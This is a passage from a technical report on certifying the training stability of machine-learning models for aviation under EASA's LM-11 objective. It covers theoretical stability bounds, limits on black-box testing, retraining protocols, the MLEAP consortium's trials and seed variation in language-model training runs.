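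The MLEAP Consortium, which wrote the mathematical definition of stability for EASA, also tested whether generalisation bounds work in practice. It started with miniature models and small data sets, then moved on to collision avoidance for drones, transcribing air traffic control instructions and finding damage on aircraft. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gave some confidence that performance on test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks.

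The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so the consortium could not generalise from one method's results. It warns that some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data. It recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and prediction intervals.

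An inconclusive bound is not evidence that a network generalises poorly, because the network may generalise well for reasons the bound does not capture. Even a precise bound on the generalisation gap would not satisfy LM-11 by itself, because two networks with equally small gaps can still disagree on many inputs.

### New theory for deep networks

In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) study fully connected, single-output networks whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. They assume that training finds the smallest weights that fit every label exactly. Gradient descent approaches such a solution only when idealised to have infinitely small steps and unlimited time.

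They compare the networks' outputs instead of their weights and allow rare large changes, much like (ε, δ)-stability. This avoids both the interpolation argument and the need to keep two sets of weights close together. They prove that the whole network is stable in this sense if its early layers compute a number that is stable and the next layer is nearly rank one, meaning it passes on little besides that number.

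The proof relies on the weights being as small as possible and on the layer after the stable early layers being close to rank one, so that it passes on little more than a single number. That number has to stay away from zero, because otherwise the later layers would need large weights to turn it into an output of 1 or −1. Since almost nothing else gets through, the later layers of two networks whose training sets differ in one example must also treat the number in nearly the same way. Without the rank condition, stable early layers don't guarantee a stable output. El Harzli and colleagues constructed a network with stable early layers, followed by a layer that is not close to rank one, whose output can change by a fixed amount when one example changes, however large the training set.

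The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable, which is a large part of what a developer would want to prove. It also assumes that some network with bounded weights could have produced the labels. Consider a network with L layers, where the bound on each layer is B and layer k has rank exactly one. The instability of the layers before k can grow by a factor of up to about B^(2L−k+1), ignoring a constant. For B = 2 and L = 10, this factor is about 520,000 if k is 2, so the result is meaningful only if the early layers' output changes by no more than about two millionths. If k is 9, the factor is only about 4,000, but the theorem then assumes that most of the network is already stable.

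Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, uses a method from control engineering. He treats the difference between two training runs as a physical system and the changed example as a persistent disturbance to it. The stability bound then depends on the size of the disturbance and how much training amplifies it. In several common cases the disturbance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a computer can search for the best bound on the amplification.

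This method covers gradient descent with or without momentum, as well as controllers learned from data by kernel methods. Fabiani's experiments show that an algorithm can converge quickly and still be sensitive to its data. The method gives a useful bound only when there is a constraint on how the gradients change with the weights. For a general neural network, the only available constraint may be smoothness, which again allows the distance to grow by a factor of 1 + sη per step.

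Other results use a different training method or reach a different conclusion. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) proves uniform-stability bounds for deep networks trained with a method that uses curvature to choose its updates, not with SGD or Adam. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) covers non-convex losses, but it bounds how close training comes to a point where the expected loss is nearly flat, which reveals little about how predictions change. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses software that formally tracks the effects of data changes through a training run.

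Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, is hard to analyse even when the training data stay fixed. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) calls it an open problem to show that Adam's weights stay bounded, and shows this for a class of strongly convex problems. *Singularity-aware Optimization via Randomized Geometric Probing* (2026) compares the uniform stability of Adam with that of a modified version, but its argument uses properties of convex functions.

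Recent work on transformers, the networks behind most language models, has concentrated on generalisation. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) deals with deep models and cites a bound by Mwigo and Dasgupta for a shallow transformer trained by gradient descent. Generalisation bounds do not necessarily limit the effect of replacing one training example. None of the stability theorems described here covers a deep transformer trained with Adam at ordinary step sizes.

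The proofs also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. They compare two training runs and assume that all the examples except one are the same. In reinforcement learning, changing one early example can lead the model to try different actions and so collect different data. The two runs may then have few examples in common.

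## Can stability be certified by testing alone?

A developer with no proof that a training algorithm is stable can run it many times and see what happens when the data change. But certifying stability this way, without assumptions about the algorithm or the data, requires enough data for dozens of separate training sets. Kim and Barber proved in 2022 that no choice of experiments avoids this requirement.

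### A tester who can't look inside

Kim and Barber treat the algorithm as a black box. The tester may run it on any data sets, real or invented, with any seeds, and may choose each run based on earlier results. The tester can also query the trained models at any inputs, but can't read the training code. The only real data are N labelled examples, and perhaps some unlabelled inputs, drawn independently from an unknown distribution.

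The tester has to decide whether the algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable when it trains on n examples from this distribution, meaning that removing one training example changes the prediction for a new data point by more than ε with probability at most δ. Kim and Barber chose this definition over uniform stability, which must hold for every possible data set and is therefore unsuitable for inference from a sample.

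If an algorithm is not (ε, δ)-stable, the tester must declare it stable with probability at most α, say 5%, whatever the algorithm and the distribution. A tester who never certifies anything meets this requirement, so a useful test also needs high power, which is the probability that it certifies a stable algorithm. Power of 5% is useless here, because a tester could achieve it by ignoring the evidence and answering "stable" at random 5% of the time.

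### Fifty-nine training sets

The simplest valid test splits the data:

1. Divide the labelled data into separate batches of n examples, and set aside one fresh input for each batch.
2. Train on a batch, then remove one example and train again with the same seed.
3. Check whether the two models' predictions at the fresh input differ by more than ε.
4. Repeat for every batch, and certify the algorithm if large changes are rare enough.

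The batches are independent, so each trial shows a large change with the same unknown probability, δ*. Suppose the tester certifies the algorithm only if every trial is clean, meaning that it shows no large change. If δ* is above 5%, the chance that all k trials are clean is below 0.95^k. That bound is 0.051 for 58 trials and 0.048 for 59, so it takes 59 clean trials to rule out a δ* above 5% with 95% confidence. For a training set of 10,000 examples, that means 590,000 labelled examples, 59 more inputs and 118 training runs. Ruling out a δ* above 1% takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes 2,995.

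Even then, a stable algorithm may fail the test. If δ* is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a large change. A test that tolerates one large change needs 93 batches and certifies the same algorithm 76% of the time.

Checking thousands of inputs per batch does not replace testing more batches, because all the predictions for a batch come from the same two models, and a fault in training may shift them all at once.

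Showing instability takes far fewer trials than showing stability. If δ* is at most 5%, a single trial produces a large change with probability at most 5%, so one large change in one planned trial is enough to reject stability at the 5% level.

### Why more runs on the same data don't help

Splitting the data looks wasteful. A tester could instead reshuffle the same examples into thousands of overlapping training sets, or fit a statistical model to them and generate new ones. Kim and Barber proved that for every valid black-box test,

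power ≤ α × ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

where κ is the number of separate training sets, each with its own test input, that the data could supply. For α = 5% and δ = 5%, the limits are:

| Separate training sets (κ) | Highest possible power if δ* = 0 | Highest possible power if δ* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 30 | 23% | 17% |
| 59 | 100% | 57% |

With up to 58 batches, the splitting test achieves these limits exactly. A clean record over so few batches is not sufficient evidence of stability, so the test uses a random draw to decide whether to certify an algorithm with a clean record, which keeps the error rate at 5%. The first row describes a developer who wants to use all the data for training. In that case, two training runs give the highest possible power, and further runs do not increase it.

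The proof relies on an instability that appears only in a case the tester never tries. For example, a tester with 10,000 examples might want to certify a perfectly stable algorithm, A, that estimates the distance to a runway, for training sets of 10,000. Distances can take infinitely many values, so there is some value, y*, that the tester will never use in any run. A second algorithm, A′, could behave just like A unless it receives 10,000 examples and one of them has the distance y*. In that case, it would shift all its predictions so far that removing any one example would change them by more than ε.

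Suppose also that in the real world y* occurs once in 194,000 examples. A training set of 10,000 then contains it slightly more than 5% of the time, so A′ is not (ε, 5%)-stable. But the tester's sample has about a 95% chance of not containing y*, and in that case every run gives the same result for A′ as for A. A valid test may certify A′ at most 5% of the time, so it can certify A at most 5%/0.95, or 5.3%, of the time.

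Resampling can't expose the trigger because it only reuses values the tester has already seen. Simulated data include new values, but never every possible value.

Even if nobody writes training code with such a trigger, ordinary code contains branches that rarely run, such as a rule that drops an input column when a value is missing or switches to other settings when training fails to converge. A developer may have good reasons to think that no such branch matters, but those reasons come from knowing the code, not from the test.

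Being able to inspect the trained models completely, or knowing that they are always linear, barely helps the tester. Kim and Barber explain that the difficulty lies in the training procedure, which can be arbitrarily complex even if the models it produces are simple. Asking for an estimate of δ* instead of a verdict doesn't help either. With data for one training set, a valid 95% upper limit on δ* is 50% or lower at most 10% of the time, even for a perfectly stable algorithm.

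### Discrete data and limited computing

This proof needs inputs or labels with infinitely many possible values, and it allows the tester unlimited training runs. Real data have finitely many values, if only because computers round numbers, and real testers have budgets. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to both conditions. Let B be the total number of examples that the tester feeds to the algorithm over all runs, and let R = (1 − δ*)/(1 − δ). With N labelled examples and U unlabelled inputs, the power of a valid test cannot exceed any of these limits:

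- **Computing:** α × R^(B/n)
- **Labels:** α × R^(N/n) / (1 − B/number of possible labels)
- **Inputs:** α × R^((N+U)/n) / (1 − B/number of possible inputs), with δ raised by 1/n

The limit for labels disappears once B reaches the number of possible labels, and likewise for inputs. This is why Luo and Barber write that, with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability. If any value could be the trigger, the tester has to be able to try them all. This is feasible for a questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions, which has 1,024 possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible values, far too many for any budget to cover.

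The limit for inputs is less severe if unlabelled data are plentiful. A developer of a yes-or-no image classifier might have 10,000 labelled images and 590,000 unlabelled ones. For δ = 5%, neither data limit then rules out high power for a perfectly stable algorithm. Luo and Barber don't show that any test achieves this power, and they leave open the problem of closing such gaps.

The computing limit applies no matter how much data there is. The proof uses an algorithm that is unstable only for some random seeds. If a fault occurs with 5.1% of seeds, ten runs will miss it 59% of the time. A developer who can afford only ten full-size training runs therefore has at most an 8.4% chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm at δ = 5%. Luo and Barber prove nearly the same limit for algorithms that use no randomness, as long as no single example is very common. This limit matters more than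 the other two for models that are very expensive to train even once.

Testing a single trained model is far easier than testing its algorithm's stability. A companion paper, *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024), separates how well one model performs from how well its algorithm performs on average over training sets. A modest set of held-out data is enough to measure the first. Measuring the second runs into the same kind of limit as testing stability, and assuming that the algorithm is stable doesn't remove that limit unless the algorithm is so stable that its models hardly vary. The statistics journal *Bernoulli* published this result in August 2026. The result fits the division in EASA's guidance, where testing the frozen model's performance is routine and meeting LM-11 is hard.

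### Ways around the theorems

All these limits assume that the tester knows nothing about the algorithm and wants a conclusion about training sets of size n from an unknown distribution. Relaxing either assumption can make certification possible.

A developer with a million examples can split them into 59 batches of about 16,900 and certify the algorithm's stability at that size. Applying the result to a model trained on the full million requires assuming that the algorithm doesn't become less stable as the dataset grows. This is often plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

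A tester who knows that the algorithm averages the five nearest of 10,000 stored examples can certify, without any data, that δ* is at most 0.05% for any distribution, because δ* is at most k/n for nearest-neighbour rules. A black-box tester would need 5,990 training sets to reach the same conclusion at 95% confidence.

Luo and Barber also suggest studying algorithms that are only partly black boxes, such as a complicated program that computes features for a simple regression. If the feature program is frozen and was built without the regression's training data, a stability proof for the regression covers the whole procedure. If the program learned its features from the same data, changing one example may also change the features, so a proof for the regression alone is not enough.

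Kim and Barber point out that the jackknife's prediction intervals only need the models to be stable on the developer's actual data set plus one new example. They suggest that this property, which is weaker than full stability, may be easier to test, but they leave the question open.

If the developer asks only about deletions from the existing data, the problem becomes finite. With a fixed seed and 10,000 examples, 10,001 training runs show exactly how each single deletion changes the predictions at any chosen inputs. Testing every set of five deletions the same way would take about 8 × 10^17 runs. A quick search may find a damaging set and so prove instability. But *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) notes that such a search can't certify that no damaging set exists, and there are simple examples where it misses one.

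Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) closed much of this gap for ordinary linear regression in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*. Their software computes a number of observations that can provably be removed, whichever ones are chosen, without reversing the sign of a given coefficient. It makes no assumptions about the data. They applied it to a study, based on 3,895 observations, of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Earlier searches had found 110 observations, or 2.8%, whose removal reverses the conclusion. The new certificate, which took 25 seconds to compute, shows that removing 0.7% or less cannot reverse it. The true threshold lies somewhere between these figures. In one regression from a study of cash transfers, the threshold is known exactly, because removing five of the 4,543 observations can reverse the sign but removing four cannot.

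The same method, which works only for linear regression, can find how many deletions it takes to move one prediction across a decision boundary. That number is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) examines the training process itself for models trained by gradient descent. In the basic version, the software keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of a single value. At every update, it calculates how far the permitted changes to the data could move the gradient and widens the limits accordingly. At the end, the limits contain every model that training could have produced from any permitted version of the data set. If all the models within the limits give the same prediction for an input, no permitted change to the data could alter that prediction. If the limits are too wide to show this, the algorithm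 may still be stable.

The MLEAP Consortium found no tool of this kind among the ten it reviewed, and this one doesn't yet work for large networks trained from scratch. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* applies it to small networks and to classifiers trained on top of frozen language models, and reports that the limits widen with network depth and training time and may become vacuous. Using larger batches and capping the size of each gradient keep them tighter.

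That paper also extends the result from one data set to the whole distribution, which a black-box tester with so little data could not do. It bounds how sensitive training would be if k examples were different, for every k up to the whole data set, and gives less weight to larger k. At its default setting and 95% confidence, the final step multiplies the largest of these weighted bounds by about 3.9 to get a limit on the average generalisation gap. An intermediate result is more useful for LM-11, because it limits how much the loss at a given input can change if someone replaces up to k examples in the actual training set.

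**Changing the algorithm.** In September 2026, Barber and Samworth still described certifying stability by testing as impossible when data are limited. They instead modify the algorithm, because averaging its output over many altered copies of the data can guarantee stability whatever the original algorithm does.

### What a regulator could accept

A regulator could accept the 59-batch test as a certificate if the applicant fixes ε, δ, n and the whole training procedure in advance. Otherwise, an applicant who tries 20 unstable procedures, each with a 5% chance of passing, can expect one to pass and could report only that one. The batches also have to be independent. Images from the same flight resemble one another, so 59 batches taken from a few flights aren't 59 independent trials.

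An algorithm that passes can still show a large change in up to 5% of cases after a single deletion, which may be too many for a safety-related system. The arithmetic is the same for any change to the data, so the regulator could ask the applicant to test a more relevant one, such as corrupting 50 labels at random in each trial instead of deleting one example.

A theorem or a tracked training run needs far less data, but the applicant must show that the software follows the procedure analysed. This includes data cleaning, the choice of settings and any rule for restarting a failed run, since any of these could introduce instability.

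Most applicants will have one training set and enough computing power for a moderate number of training runs on overlapping parts of it. A regulator should treat these runs as a search for instability. If the runs reveal none, the applicant can still argue for stability by stating what else must be true and giving reasons to believe it. For example, the applicant may need to argue that no rare value in the data triggers different behaviour in the code. LM-11 allows this kind of argument because it requires only an analysis.

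## How is stability measured by retraining?

A developer can measure stability by training on the original data and on slightly altered versions of it, then comparing the models on the same test inputs. With one training set of ordinary size, this can reveal instability and show how large it is, but it can't certify that an algorithm is stable. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the data from that of the random seed.

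### A protocol for LM-11

EASA doesn't prescribe a procedure, but an applicant could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the whole training procedure, including any automatic tuning, and set aside one test set for all comparisons.
2. Choose a change to the data that matches a realistic worry, and fix its size.
3. Create several altered data sets, each with its own random choice of which examples to change.
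4. Train several models on the original data and on each altered set, with different seeds.
5. Compare the models' predictions, both overall and within important groups of inputs, such as landings in rain.
6. Check the results against a threshold set before the first run.

| Change to the data | What it imitates | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one example | One missing or rejected example | The effect is often too small to distinguish from chance |
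| Drop k% at random | A smaller collection effort | Performance may fall simply because there is less data |
| Bootstrap | A fresh collection from the same source | This is a large change, not a small one |
| Relabel k% | Labelling mistakes | Random mistakes may do less harm than systematic ones |

A bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original set, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

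The threshold should come from the safety analysis. For example, the applicant might require that retraining with 0.5% of the images relabelled change at most one percentage point more of the predictions than retraining with a new seed. The applicant might also require that accuracy fall by no more than two percentage points in any kind of weather.

The applicant also needs to know how small an effect the experiment could detect, because finding no effect may only mean that there were too few runs. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small language models to measure the effect of inserting one passage of text into the training data. They chose their main measure and comparison before training began. They found no significant difference between the effects of two passages, and calculated that they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032 on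 their scale.

### Separating the seed from the data

A prediction varies across training runs for two reasons, and *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) separates them with the law of total variance:

total variance = Var_S(E_r[prediction | S]) + E_S(Var_r[prediction | S]).

The first term measures the effect of the data, which is how much the predictions, averaged over seeds r, differ between training sets S. The second term measures the effect of the seed, which is the variance across seeds on one training set, averaged over training sets.

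Suppose a model estimates the probability that a runway is clear. A developer trains four models on each of three data sets, using a new seed for all twelve runs, and gets these results for one test image:

| Data set | Predictions of the four models | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| Altered, version 1 | 0.56, 0.68, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.0039 |
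| Altered, version 2 | 0.70, 0.74, 0.84, 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.0039 |

The average of the three variances, 0.004, estimates the effect of the seed. The three means have a variance of 0.0025, but this still includes some effect of the seed, because the mean of four runs has a variance of 0.004/4, or 0.001. Subtracting this leaves 0.0015 for the data, about 27% of the total variance of 0.0055. A developer who trained only one model per data set would have attributed all of the variance to the data. Three data sets give only a rough estimate, so a real experiment would use more of them and average over many test images.

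The same subtraction works for prediction disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. If models trained on the same data with different seeds disagree on 8% of images, and models trained on different versions of the data disagree on 11%, changing the data adds 3 percentage points. With two possible answers, the expected disagreement between independent runs is twice the variance of the answer, so the contributions from the seed and the data add up to the total.

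In some experiments, the seed affects results more than the data does. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) tested ten small training sets in ten different orders each, for 100 runs. Order explained 53% to 90% of the variance in translation quality when the sets had 100 examples, and 65% to 94% when they had 500.

Using the same seed for both data sets often doesn't cancel out chance in neural networks, because a tiny change can alter the course of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent sources would have combined to give about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, but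 they suggest that either disturbance alone can produce most of the variation. A small change to the data may have a similar effect.

Comparisons with a shared seed and averages over seeds therefore measure different things. If an engineer corrects ten labels and retrains with the same seed, the comparison shows how much the model in service will change, whether or not the labels themselves mattered. The average over seeds shows whether the corrections change the typical model. An applicant should report both.

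### Choosing a metric

Suppose two runway classifiers each get 950 of 1,000 test images right. Fifty of the images show rain. The first classifier gets 45 of these right and the second gets 30, but the second makes 15 fewer mistakes on the dry-weather images. If they differ on no other images, the classifiers have the same overall accuracy and disagree on 3% of images, but accuracy in rain is 90% for the first and 60% for the second.

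The accuracy gap is the easiest of these metrics to calculate and the least informative. As *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) points out, models with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as few as 1% of inputs or as many as 19%. The gap can also overstate how much models differ in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. But after long training, a seed's advantage on one set of test images was almost uncorrelated with its performance on another, so the gap was mostly due to chance.

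Prediction disagreement includes every answer that changes between two training runs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that it can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because two models that are both right must agree. Two models with 1% error can therefore disagree on at most 2% of inputs from the test distribution. When error rates are higher, this bound is looser, so the developer has to measure disagreement directly.

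In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured stability by retraining on nine chemistry data sets with between 304 and 4,658 training molecules. For each data set, they trained ten small networks on separate bootstrap samples of the training data and compared all 45 pairs. The two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the data set, but they predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules.

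Each bootstrap had its own training seed, so these figures include the effect of the seed as well as the data. However, averaging five networks with different seeds on the same bootstrap, which should remove most of the seed's effect, did not consistently reduce the disagreement. This suggests that the data was the main cause, unlike in the translation experiment. The training sets were small, and a bootstrap changes them a great deal.

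Comparing output probabilities also shows how firmly the models disagree. Prastalo and Jablonka used a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows quickly when both are confident and contradict each other. The data set with the most changed answers, on the heat stability of porous materials, had the lowest average divergence, 0.38. The AMES data set had fewer changed answers (15.2%) but a divergence of 1.12. Many of the changes in the heat-stability data were probably near-ties, where a small shift in probability changed the answer. Confident reversals are worse for safety, because a rule that refers uncertain cases to a person won't catch them.

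Safety engineers usually care most about the largest change within any group of inputs. But with twenty groups, one will probably change noticeably even if only the seed differs. The developer should therefore compare the largest change after altering the data with the largest change between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

### Why distance between weights misleads

A developer could also compare the models' weights directly, which requires no test data. Speck and Shepard's experiment shows why this is a poor measure of stability. For each of eight seeds, they trained one 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on the original data and three on data with one of about 2.4 million text segments replaced. The replacement contained a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented one, or random characters. Models with the same seed were identical until step 200 of 9,536,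 when they reached the changed segment.

By the end of training, the distance between the weights of an altered model and its unaltered twin was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights as far as the prose did, so the distance gave no information about what the model had read. The 44% therefore does not show that one segment of text matters nearly half as much as a change of seed.

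Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above a straight line between two models' losses when their weights are mixed in varying proportions. A high barrier means the models have settled in separate low-loss regions. The barrier between an altered model and its twin was only 3% of the barrier between seeds. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the barrier between seeds was close to the highest loss a model is likely to have, but the contrast is large.

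The effect of the passage shrank as the distance between weights grew. Fifty steps after the change, models that had seen a prose passage predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other passage, and the distance between their weights and those of their twins was about 1.4. By the end, the difference in prediction was no longer detectable, and the distance had grown to about 235.

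*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found a strong relationship between distance and barrier in image classifiers trained from scratch, but little or none in fine-tuned language models. It also notes that two networks with no barrier between them can still treat individual inputs differently. For LM-11, an applicant should therefore compare predictions.

### The MLEAP trials

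The MLEAP Consortium, which defined stability by comparing the performance of models trained on overlapping data sets, tried LM-11 on several systems. The first was a network that classifies images from the Rosetta space mission by whether they contain a crater. The consortium started with about 1,000 training images, removed more and more of them while keeping the two classes balanced, and retrained the network after each removal.

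Accuracy on the remaining training images started at about 97%, then swung by up to 20 percentage points. It fell sharply after about 10% of the images had been removed and recovered at about 12%. Most of the drop occurred on images with craters. The crater images removed just before the drop mostly showed craters from directly above, while those removed just before the recovery showed them at an angle of about 30°. The consortium concluded that the network had learned two kinds of crater image and did badly when one kind outnumbered the other. This explanation is plausible, but the consortium found the pattern only after seeing the results. Retraining with only overhead views removed, using several random seeds, would test it.

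In another test, the consortium removed one image from each class, retrained, and put the images back before removing the next pair. Some of these removals caused large drops in test accuracy.

When the same tests were run on a much larger set of heartbeat recordings, in five classes, accuracy on the training data fell by only a few points until more than 80% of the recordings had been removed. Test accuracy varied more and dropped sharply in three of the five classes. Removing a single recording from each class changed test accuracy by around 10 points in either direction, which the consortium took as a sign that training was sensitive to the data.

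That conclusion is doubtful because the consortium reports no control runs on unchanged data. Five recordings out of tens of thousands are unlikely to cause such large swings, which may be ordinary variation between runs. Ten runs on the full data set would have shown how large that variation is.

The consortium then tested a system that uses YOLOv5, an object detector with more than 21 million parameters, to find damage in photographs of aircraft. Training the detector on 330,000 everyday images took four days, so the consortium repeated only the fine-tuning, which used 3,695 Airbus images and took a few minutes. It gradually removed images and measured performance on two classes of damage, labelled dent_al and dent_lb.

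For dent_al, performance stayed around 55% even after the consortium removed more than 60% of the images. For dent_lb, it started around 10%, fluctuated, and rose markedly when about 70% of the images were gone. The consortium concluded that fine-tuning seemed to tolerate considerable variation in the data and might not need so many images.

Only the dent_al result supports this claim. Even there, a steady score doesn't show that the models kept finding the same dents. The consortium also reports an average precision of 80% for dent_al after fine-tuning on all the images, but doesn't explain how this relates to the 55%. And the trial doesn't show what would happen if the 330,000 first-stage images had been different.

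The consortium could not complete the test for a system that transcribes air traffic control instructions. The larger of its two Wav2Vec speech models, with 317 million parameters, did not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on the server's graphics processor. The consortium estimated that a single training run on the ordinary processor would take 2,000 days, so a small experiment with five seeds on each of five data sets would take 137 years.

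A smaller model with 95 million parameters trained in 10 hours on the graphics processor, or 41 hours without it. But its word error rate was about 1.0, compared with 0.35 for the original model. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A stability test on a model this inaccurate would be pointless, because models that get nearly everything wrong can still be very consistent.

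The consortium could not test LM-11 for collision avoidance in drones because it had only networks that someone else had trained, and the original training was unavailable.

The consortium recommends testing LM-11 statistically, by slicing the training set in several ways, but warns that the cost and number of training runs may severely limit such testing. It adds that an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers or to equally expensive ones. The 2,000-day estimate is for one unsuitable server, and better hardware would greatly reduce it. But many applicants will have less to spend on a single objective than the project's budget, which was €1.475 million over two years according to EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024).

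### Repeated training of language models

Researchers have retrained much larger networks, usually to find out how far they can trust a result from a single run. Most of these studies change the random seed and keep the data the same, so they measure how much results vary by chance. A developer would have to distinguish any effect of the data from this variation.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, produced the largest public collection. It contains 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training software shuffled and grouped the documents. Average scores on most benchmarks were similar across seeds, but individual answers were not. On two sets of science questions, Cohen's kappa between seeds was only about 0.5. With four equally common answers, this would mean that two models chose the same answer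 to 62.5% of the questions.

Two of the ten largest models did much worse than the others, after sudden jumps in their training loss. Such occasional failures may matter more than the typical spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, and one run scored about 8 points lower than the other two. That difference was larger than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training recipe. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated identical experiments three times and found that the same preliminary training sometimes helped a model and sometimes harmed it.

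Other repeated runs suggest different typical spreads. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found little variation in an average over many tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences on individual benchmarks, even when the runs used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights.

Some studies make a tiny change during training and keep everything else identical. Kwok and colleagues did this with a small image classifier and found that changing a single weight at the start was enough to make two runs end in separate low-loss regions. The same change had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. Worst-case bounds for neural networks allow the distance between two runs to grow exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth and did not find it.

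Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but in some language models, longer pre-training (the first stage of training, on general text) made fine-tuning less stable.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, found that sensitivity can also be high later in training. They changed the weights of a small language model very slightly at step 2,000 of 5,000. After 200 more steps, the altered model's most likely next word or word fragment differed from the original's in 35.7% of cases, although the loss was nearly the same. On 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers.

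Liu and colleagues explain that many of the changed predictions were close calls, so reversing them hardly affects the average loss, and improvements on some questions offset declines on others. The later checkpoint was probably more stable partly because the training steps were smaller by then. Across ten checkpoints, step size correlated at 0.98 with the distance between the two runs' later updates.

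| Study | Models | Runs | What varied | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million parameters | 50 | Seed | Kappa about 0.5; 2 of the 10 largest models failed |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 8 seeds | Seed | Wide differences on several benchmarks |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 billion | 3 | Seed | Average scores of 54.0 to 54.5 |
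| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35 billion, fine-tuned | 3 | Seed | Two scores near 76, one of 68.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 77 million and 1.5 billion | 364 pairs | Mostly tiny changes during training | 35.7% of next-word predictions after the change at step 2,000; about 2.3% in the larger model |
| Speck and Shepard | 124 million | 32 | One text segment, and seed | Loss barrier 3% of that between seeds |

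Of the studies in the table, only Speck and Shepard's measures the effect of replacing a training example. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also departs from the usual focus on seeds. It kept the training seed fixed and varied the random selection of training documents. The standard deviation of the average benchmark score was at most 0.56 percentage points, about the same as when the training seed varied. This is reassuring about average performance, but it doesn't measure how many individual answers changed.

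### When a model is too costly to train twice

Training a large language model even once may take most of a developer's computing budget. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models, so most of its results come from single runs. A developer who can't retrain repeatedly has to rely on substitutes that need less compute.

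One option is to retrain smaller versions of the model. Van der Wal and colleagues' results partly support this, because models of all five sizes went through similar stages of learning at similar times. But the failed runs were all at the largest size. If each smaller model had also had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of no failures in 40 runs would have been about 0.01%. Retraining small models can therefore miss a problem that appears only at a larger scale.

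They may also exaggerate instability. Liu and colleagues found far less disagreement in the larger model, about 2.3%. However, that model had already completed its original training, which may explain the lower disagreement instead of its size. A developer could separate the two explanations by running the same protocol on models of several sizes, changing the same share of the data at the same stage of training, and checking whether the effect shrinks or grows with size. The developer would still be assuming that the trend extends to the full-size model.

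Another substitute is to repeat only the fine-tuning, as the MLEAP Consortium did with the damage detector. This may miss most of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes 89.9% of the variance in its fine-tuned models' results to the pre-training seed. It also paired the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data orders from the other nine, and pre-trained a model for each of the 90 pairs. Neither the weights nor the data order of a successful seed did especially well in new pairs, so a developer can't find good initial weights once and expect them to work with every data order. Repeatedly fine-tuning one fixed pre-trained model can still show how stable the fine-tuning is.

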